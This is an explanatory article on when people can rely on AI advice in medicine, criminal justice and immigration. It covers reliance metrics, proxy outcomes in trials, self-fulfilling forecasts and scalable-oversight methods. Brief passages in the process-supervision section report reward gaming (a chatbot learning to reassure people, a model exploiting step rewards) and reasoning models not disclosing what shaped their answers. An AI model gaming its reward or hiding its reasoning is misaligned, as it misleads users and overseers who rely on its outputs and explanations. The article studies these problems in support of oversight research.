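# Deploying AI advice in health, criminal justice and human rights: when people can rely on it, and how far to extend its use

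## What AI advice, trust and reliance mean

AI advice is a recommendation, score or answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a person may accept or reject before acting. It matters most in high-stakes domains, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or rights. In medicine, a patient with high blood pressure might ask a chatbot whether to start tablets she would take for decades, and the harm from a bad answer could take twenty years to appear. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. In a criminal court, a judge deciding on bail might read a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss the trial or commit another offence. In an immigration office, an official might read a machine summary of an asylum claim before, or instead of, the claimant's own statement.

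The patient, the judge and the official still make the decision, whereas an automated decision takes effect without anyone having to agree to it. The bail score is advice as long as the judge can read it and release the defendant anyway. It would become an automated decision if a rule jailed everyone above a fixed score. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. The official can reject the summary, but if it omits an account of torture, she can find that out only by reading the full file, which the summary was meant to save her from doing. Research mostly assumes that the user has more control over the decision than this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, and every definition of good reliance they found leaves the human in control of the final decision and responsible for it.

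The user is the person who receives the advice and decides whether to follow it. The decision subject is the person whom the decision is about. The patient is both, but the judge and the official are users who decide about someone else, the defendant or the claimant. The same error can expose the user and the decision subject to different risks. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give the example of a credit score in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A loan officer who follows a wrong score risks lending to a borrower who defaults, while an applicant risks being refused a loan he deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. For the same reason, a judge's confidence in a risk score is poor evidence that the score is safe for defendants.

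### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system despite the risk that it is wrong. Reliance is what the user does with the advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, explains why trust does not always lead to reliance. A person's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude towards it, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to an action, reliance, if circumstances allow. (Other authors define trust as the intention, a willingness to be vulnerable, which is still distinct from the action.) An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust. People can also rely on advice from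 someone they do not trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is his best option.

A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task. Jacovi and colleagues define it in terms of a contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the system will do, and call a system trustworthy to that contract if it can keep it. A chatbot might keep a contract to explain what a drug does but break one to weigh the drug against a user's kidney disease. Overall accuracy does not determine trustworthiness either. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a yes/no task, no better than chance, but right more often on some recognisable group of cases. A user who knows which group it is has reason to rely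 on the model for those cases only.

Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust, and their review gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of having them. Because trust can be appropriate on average but wrong in particular cases, Lee and See also consider how finely it reflects differences in capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole (specificity). Suppose that a risk score predicts missed court dates well and violent offences badly. A judge who places the same moderate trust in both predictions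 may have about the right level of trust on average, but trusts the first too little and the second too much.

Trust can also match reliability by luck. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If someone believes a prediction because the screen looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even when the prediction is good, because she would believe it just as firmly if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust, and Mehrotra and colleagues point out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. An organisation would notice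 the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust after a bad update, when only warranted trust should fall.

### Why a survey of trust does not measure reliance

Asking staff how much they trust an AI system gives an organisation only weak evidence of how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with their tendency to take its recommendations. The correlation was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Similarly, in a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

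Rewording the question to ask about reliance does not help much. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, showed 285 American adults pieces of financial advice and asked whether they would trust the advice and whether they would feel comfortable following it, though nobody had to act on it. They call the second answer "intended reliance". A statistical model built largely on the participants' other ratings, including trust, explained 83% of its variation. That is far above 18%, probably because all the measures are opinions that the same person gave about the same text.

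People may not distinguish the concepts when they answer. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each, and asked how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The participants, none of them recruited for medical expertise, struggled to tell the three questions apart, so a clinic that collected only the trust rating could not be sure which question its patients had answered. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the user perceives risk, and conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

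### Two measures of reliance

The alternative is to count decisions, but what this measures depends on which decisions are counted. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of the final decisions and eight report the share of decisions that agree with the AI. Neither figure shows whether users told good advice from bad. About ten of the studies also count how often users follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object to this count because a user who "follows" right advice may already have held the same view.

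Schemmer and colleagues therefore record the user's own judgement of a case before showing her the advice, and then record her final decision. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They leave out the four in which the advice matches the user's first judgement, because if she then sticks with that judgement, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice or on herself. They calculate two rates from the other four.

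Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which users adopt right advice after a wrong first judgement:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches to the right advice ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep a right judgement against wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps the right judgement ÷ all cases in which the user was right and the advice wrong

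Both rates run from 0 to 1. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong, and over-reliance means giving up a correct judgement for wrong advice. These terms describe the errors without explaining why people make them. One possible cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. One possible cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.

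Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right about exactly half. With plain advice, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%, so under-reliance was much the bigger problem. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 39%, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and their relative self-reliance was similar, at 69%. Average trust scores on a questionnaire were 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so they would not have revealed the difference in AI reliance. People who trusted the AI more tended to adopt right advice more often and resist wrong advice less often, but both links were very weak.

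Measuring only one of the two rates can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But they also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1% and 25%, compared with no explanation. Tracking only how often people adopted right advice would have shown the improvement and missed the decline.

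### A worked example

The table covers 1,000 invented yes/no cases. In the column for the user with advice, she adopts the AI's answer in 100 of the 200 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 70 of the 100 cases where only she is right.

| Who is right before the user sees the advice | Cases | Right: user alone | Right: AI alone | Right: user with advice | Right: perfect reliance |
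|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 650 | 650 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Only the AI | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Only the user | 100 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 850 (85%) | 820 (82%) | 950 (95%) |

Her relative AI reliance is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance 70 ÷ 100, or 70%. The advice lifts her from 75% to 82%, yet the pair does worse than the AI would alone. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition under which a pair beats its AI. Putting a person in charge gains the AI errors that she resists and loses the right advice that she turns down, so the pair comes out ahead only if

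relative self-reliance × 100 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 200

She gains 70 cases by resisting wrong advice and loses 100 by rejecting right advice, which leaves her 30 cases behind the AI, at 82% against 85%. If she still rejected half of the right advice, she would only match the AI even by resisting all 100 of its errors. If she still resisted only 70 errors, she would have to adopt right advice in more than 130 of the 200 cases to beat it. Whether 82% is good enough depends on the alternative. If a judge has to decide anyway, it should be compared with the 75% she gets right without the AI.

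The final score also doesn't show what kind of errors the pair makes. A user who adopted right advice in 170 of the 200 cases and resisted wrong advice in none of the 100 would also reach 82%. Her errors would include 100 of over-reliance and 30 of under-reliance, the reverse of the table, so a remedy that suited one user could harm the other. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues more generally that research often conflates reliance with the quality of decisions. Leaving out the user's first judgement also hides how often she was already right. The user in the table ends up in line with right advice in 750 of 850 cases, or 88%, but in 650 of those she had the answer before seeing the advice.

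The arithmetic assumes that the user keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, which happens in 700 of the 1,000 cases. Schemmer and colleagues attach the same condition to their inequality. If she reversed 20 of the 650 answers that both had right, the pair's accuracy would fall to 80%, but neither rate would change. The 95% figure for perfect reliance depends on the same assumption, because in the other 50 cases of agreement, both are wrong and the advice confirms her mistake.

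Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which is that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. The table can illustrate the problem. Suppose the user has no way to tell in advance when the AI is wrong. When they disagree, the AI is right in 200 cases out of 300, so she does best to follow it every time, which gives 85% accuracy. Her relative self-reliance is then zero, and she is counted as over-relying on the AI 100 times even though she made the best choice available. Schemmer and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting their analysis to tasks in which a good share of the AI's errors follow a pattern that a person could learn to spot. Anyone applying the measures to a new system has to check whether its errors follow such a pattern before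 blaming the user for a low score.

Asking people for a first judgement also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that in their experiment it anchored people to their own answers and so made them less likely to adopt correct advice. An official who opens the AI summary before the file never forms a judgement without it. For such cases, Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing judgement from cases that people have solved without AI, but this too is an approximation. The people in these experiments are also seldom those who would use the advice at work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay users or paid online participants.

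Calculating either rate also requires knowing the right answer, as the hotel-review experimenters did before they began. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. In other cases, a correct answer may exist but be unavailable when it is needed. The patient may learn only after decades whether taking the tablets was a good idea, and if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether he would have come back for his trial.

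## Checking advice whose results take years to appear

The patient deciding on blood-pressure tablets faces four obstacles to finding out whether the advice was right. The results take years to appear. If she takes the tablets, nobody will see how she would have fared without them. A forecast of her health can change her treatment, and so change the result doctors later use to judge the forecast. She and her doctor may also disagree about whether a slightly lower risk of stroke is worth decades of side effects.

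### Delay and proxy outcomes

When results take years to appear, researchers often measure a proxy outcome, a result they can observe soon that stands in for the one that matters. Blood pressure is a proxy for strokes, and tumour shrinkage is a proxy for survival. A proxy is a safe guide only if a treatment that improves it also improves the final outcome. A proxy that usually tracks the final outcome can still mislead, because a drug can improve the proxy without reducing the underlying risk, or can cause a separate harm.

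The standard example of a misleading proxy comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which American researchers ran in the late 1980s. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, in the belief that this would reduce deaths. The CAST researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate among patients whose extra beats they had been shown to suppress. An AI system that recommended them in 1985 would probably have scored well against both heart recordings and expert opinion.

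In breast screening, researchers waited for a later outcome, although they could already compare AI scores with old results. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancers were detected between screenings. This method avoids the wait, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the AI's warnings.

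The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested that directly. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, the AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

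The early results covered detection. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, a rise of 29%, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. But detection is a proxy too, because screening can find tumours that would never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis), and finding more of those doesn't help anyone.

The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18,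 so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers showed that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, as they had set out to do, but not that it reduces interval cancers. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from the trial's home institution, Lund University, reports "12 per cent fewer" (82 against 93) without mentioning that chance could explain the difference.

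Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening caught, also rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. It depends partly on the number of cancers found, so it would have risen to about 78% even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes a more favourable view of the extra cancers because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

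MASAI is still much better evidence about advice than an accuracy score, because it tested the software together with the radiologists who used it and included a control group screened without it. But interval cancers are a proxy for deaths, and the software changed during the nearly five years between the first woman's enrolment and publication. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with the newer version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0% for version 1.7). A hospital that buys version 2.1 therefore has evidence from a trial of version 1.7 and a retrospective comparison of the two versions.

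Researchers can publish an early proxy without letting it replace the later outcome if they commit in advance to reporting both. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, selected women who had a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. Those who agreed to take part were randomly assigned to receive either an extra MRI scan or no extra scan. Under the trial's protocol, the researchers first report the cancers found by MRI, then report advanced cancers after 27 months of follow-up.

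### The result of the option not taken

If a patient takes tablets to prevent a stroke and never has one, we can't tell whether the tablets prevented it or she would have been fine without them. Bail courts similarly can't see what defendants they keep in jail would have done if released. A randomised trial can estimate a treatment's effect on a group, though not on any one person, because the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without it. A model that forecasts disease from medical records has no such comparison.

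Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) introduced Delphi-2M, an ambitious model of this kind, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They adapted the design behind GPT language models. Delphi-2M processes a person's diagnoses in order, as a language model processes words, and predicts which disease will come next and when. They trained it on data from 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about 500,000 volunteers. The model covers more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years.

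The researchers used old records to check long-range forecasts without waiting years for the results. They gave the model the first part of a person's history and compared its forecast with the rest. They measured discrimination, the ability to rank people by risk, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who develops a disease gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In 100,639 people left out of the training data, the average AUC was about 0.76, falling to 0.70 for forecasts made ten years ahead. In Danish records covering 1.93 million people, the average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. The predicted rates also closely matched the number of cases in each five-year age band.

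Forecasts for individuals were much less certain. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's health from age 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct in the first year and under 14% after twenty years. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time. For heart disease and dementia, the model performed about as well as the risk scores that doctors already use. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test.

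These tests support using Delphi-2M to estimate how much disease a population will have, and perhaps to pick out people who need a closer look. They don't show that anyone would be better off following advice based on it. Suppose it gave the patient a 20% risk of stroke. To decide about the tablets, she needs to know her risk with and without them. The 20% reflects what happened to people with similar histories, some of whom took tablets and some of whom did not, so it gives her neither figure. The model's inputs don't include prescriptions, which Shmatko and colleagues list among possible additions. They also warn against treating the links the model finds between diseases as causes that someone could act on.

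Some of those links come from the way the data were collected. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people with none. Part of this difference may reflect real illness, but part arises because UK Biobank lacks hospital records for some participants. A forecast based on that pattern can still score well on more UK Biobank data, but a clinic that used it to decide whom to check could overlook a sick person who had stayed away from hospital.

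A different kind of model estimates what would happen to a patient under each treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls this prediction under intervention. Ideally, the model learns from randomised trials. If it learns from ordinary records, its developers must assume that the records capture every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others. If doctors gave the tablets mainly to people who already looked frail, and the records don't show frailty, the tablets will appear to cause strokes.

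### Advice that changes the outcome it predicts

A medical forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, because it can determine who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The hospital trains a model on its past records to predict who will survive for six months, then treats only the patients with good forecasts. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get bad forecasts. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

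The figures in the table are invented. The hospital used to treat everyone. Under the new rule, it treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors under the new rule |
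|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 70% | 70 | 70 (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 (untreated) |
| Total | 200 | | 110 | 90 |

The rule causes 20 additional deaths within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. Its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has grown from 30 percentage points to 50. The hospital can't see its mistake in the new records because the patients who might have proved the forecast wrong went untreated.

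Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a treatment helps every group and a hospital withdraws it from patients predicted to do badly, those patients do worse and the AUC does not fall, however accurate the model was on old records. In their simulations, treatment effects of ordinary size were enough to produce harmful cases, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes/no fact about each patient, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and doctors who always follow the model's threshold. A doctor who still treated some of the patients predicted to do badly would save some of them, so the harm also depends on how closely doctors follow the model.

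The hospital could notice the change by checking the model's calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as it predicts. The model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive. The hospital can't tell from this whether the model helped or harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it hasn't changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, as a harmful one does.

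Retraining the model on recent records can then make things worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give an example from intensive care. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After many such deaths, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients, even if ECMO has since improved enough to save some of them.

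A good model can also seem inaccurate when doctors prevent the harm it predicts. In another of their examples, a model warns that the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis is about to fall dangerously. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The warning then seems exaggerated, and a hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might switch it off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. As a cheaper, partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced and looking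 for patients whom doctors treated despite a bad forecast. That requires a record of who saw which forecast and what they did next. A chatbot that tells a patient further treatment is pointless can have the same effect as the hospital's model, and her doctors may never learn of the conversation.

Some self-fulfilling forecasts don't harm the patient but still remove the evidence needed to check them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the forecast changes only how the outcome came about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient would have died anyway, they still can't learn from the death whether the forecast was right.

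### Disagreement about what counts as a good result

The table gives the number of survivors at six months. The hospital originally aimed to reduce side effects, and its new rule spares 100 people radiotherapy. Some of them might prefer that to a better chance of living a few months longer. More survival data would not settle this disagreement, which is about how much survival and comfort are worth. Someone must likewise specify which outcome is preferable before the proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues can be used to classify a model as harmful.

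Trials that look purely technical also involve similar choices. MASAI's 20% margin meant that its researchers would accept AI-supported reading unless it might raise interval cancers by more than a fifth. At the control group's rate, that is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service short of radiologists might accept that risk in return for 44% less reading, but a woman invited for screening might not. The results made the choice easier, because the observed interval-cancer rate was lower with AI and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers had also chosen the main outcome and the margin beforehand, so they couldn't pick whichever measure turned out best.

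It helps to separate forecasts from judgements about how much each outcome matters when checking advice to an individual patient. Researchers can check whether tablets lower the risk of stroke by the amount stated and cause dizziness in the stated share of people. But whether the patient should take them also depends on how much she minds dizziness. A system that gives only a final recommendation has to make that judgement for her, and so do researchers who mark the recommendation right or wrong.

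### Judging the reasoning when there is no result

For many questions, no trial is under way and no proxy is reliable. Ought, a research organisation that was developing an AI research assistant, argued in 2022 that developers should then use process supervision. People break a task into steps they understand, and train and check the system on each step. Outcome supervision instead adjusts a system according to how good its final results are. Ought compares process supervision with the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope. Before the launch, engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

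One of Ought's examples is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. The system would clarify what she wants from them and then search for studies. For each study, it would check whether the participants resembled her, whether the researchers had assigned the supplement at random and whether the risk of bias was low. It would discard the studies that failed these checks and summarise the rest. For the patient with high blood pressure, a doctor could check in an afternoon whether a system had found the right trials, noted that they excluded people with kidney disease and copied the results correctly. She could catch a mistake at any of those steps without waiting twenty years.

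Ought claims that the method allows AI to help with questions that have no outcome data, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines. It also claims that the method gives the system less opportunity to game a measure, because a system trained on proxies may learn to produce results that only seem good. For instance, a health chatbot trained on patients' ratings could learn to reassure people even when they have reason to worry.

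The main objection to building systems from separate, understandable steps is that developers won't keep to them. A reader of Ought's post argued that the people who maintain a system would face strong pressure to train it end to end on the result they care about, and questioned why they would preserve the steps. Another reader replied that maintainers should also worry about a system trained only on results, with no insight into how it gets them, because it may fail in situations unlike its training. Ought largely concedes that the pressure exists, noting that end-to-end systems overtook more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

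Developments in 2025 supported this worry. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on mathematics and coding largely by rewarding correct final answers. It reported that rewarding individual steps had not been worthwhile, because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit the reward. That result comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check at once, so it is weaker evidence about health advice, where there may be no final answer to reward and the realistic alternative to checking steps is a proxy such as user ratings.

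Written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Ought's proposal is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary chatbot, because each step is a separate task whose output feeds the next. A clinic that only reads a chatbot's explanation is not doing process supervision in Ought's sense.

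Even faithful reasoning can be wrong in a way that no reviewer notices. Before CAST, the argument for suppressing extra heartbeats was sensible: the beats predicted death and the drugs reduced the beats, so the drugs should reduce deaths. A reviewer could have confirmed both premises and approved the conclusion. Process supervision catches misread studies and bad arithmetic, and a good reviewer may spot that a conclusion rests on a proxy, but checking the reasoning can't replace a trial that measures the outcome itself.

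### Sandwiching

Process supervision needs reviewers who can tell a good step from a bad one, but the patient and most users of a medical chatbot can't. Sandwiching tests whether non-experts can supervise a system that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took the design from a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The name comes from choosing a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts judge at the end how well the non-experts did.

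Bowman and colleagues give an example from medicine. People with no clinical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and they could not consult a doctor or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stayed consistent and came with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then check the advice. If the method worked on many tasks like this, there would be some reason to use it where no expert could check the answer.

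Their own experiment was simpler and used multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a short story of about 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes. Five people worked on each task and could question a chatbot however they liked. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help.

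| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The participants outperformed the model by cross-examining it. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to test each option separately, and asked for quotations they could look up. But they also accepted false claims that sounded confident. On the exam questions, the group's combined answers were right only 81% of the time when they carried 99% confidence, the highest possible. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method is not strong enough for high-stakes use. They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which tactics worked. Nobody could give that feedback on advice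 whose result is still unknown. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots, but a better model's remaining errors can also be harder for a non-expert to notice.

More structured methods may help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People who questioned two AI advisers arguing opposite sides judged the claims more accurately, by up to about 10%, than people who questioned only one. As in sandwiching, the researchers could measure this only because they already knew which claims were true.

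This dependence on known answers is the main objection to sandwiching for long-term advice. Experts can confirm that non-experts have extracted what experts believe, but the experts may be wrong. Many cardiologists before CAST would have approved advice to take encainide. Bowman and colleagues reply that the experts are there to test the method, and that the aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, without expert correction, across a wide range of tasks. A clinic could then have some confidence in the same method on a question that experts can't answer. That confidence would depend on the new question resembling the old ones, and a question whose answer is twenty years away may differ in the respect that matters, as encainide did in the link between heartbeats and deaths.

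## Testing health advice with the people who will use it

A chatbot can answer medical questions well and still leave its users no better off. A patient has to describe her symptoms, recognise the useful part of the reply and act on it, and she can make a mistake at any step. An ordinary accuracy test covers none of these steps, because researchers write the question and mark the answer themselves.

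### What patients get from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what is lost when medical advice passes from a model to a patient. Their randomised experiment, published in 2026, involved 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that people might notice at home, including gallstones, pneumonia and a severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

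Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a response and named the conditions that led to their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

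When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group at a little under half of cases.

| Share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
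|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The conversations account for a loss of about 26 percentage points, averaged over the three models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the illness.

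An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. They would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random. The researchers explain in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article for general readers, that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they wrote their answers. Under-reliance describes this poorly, because someone who overlooks the right diagnosis hasn't decided to reject it.

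Choosing the right response matters more than naming the illness, because a person who goes to hospital with a dangerous headache will get help whatever they think is causing it. Chatbot users chose the right response in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, so even users who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

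Two participants with the headache scenario show how much can depend on one detail. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first person whether theirs had come on suddenly too.

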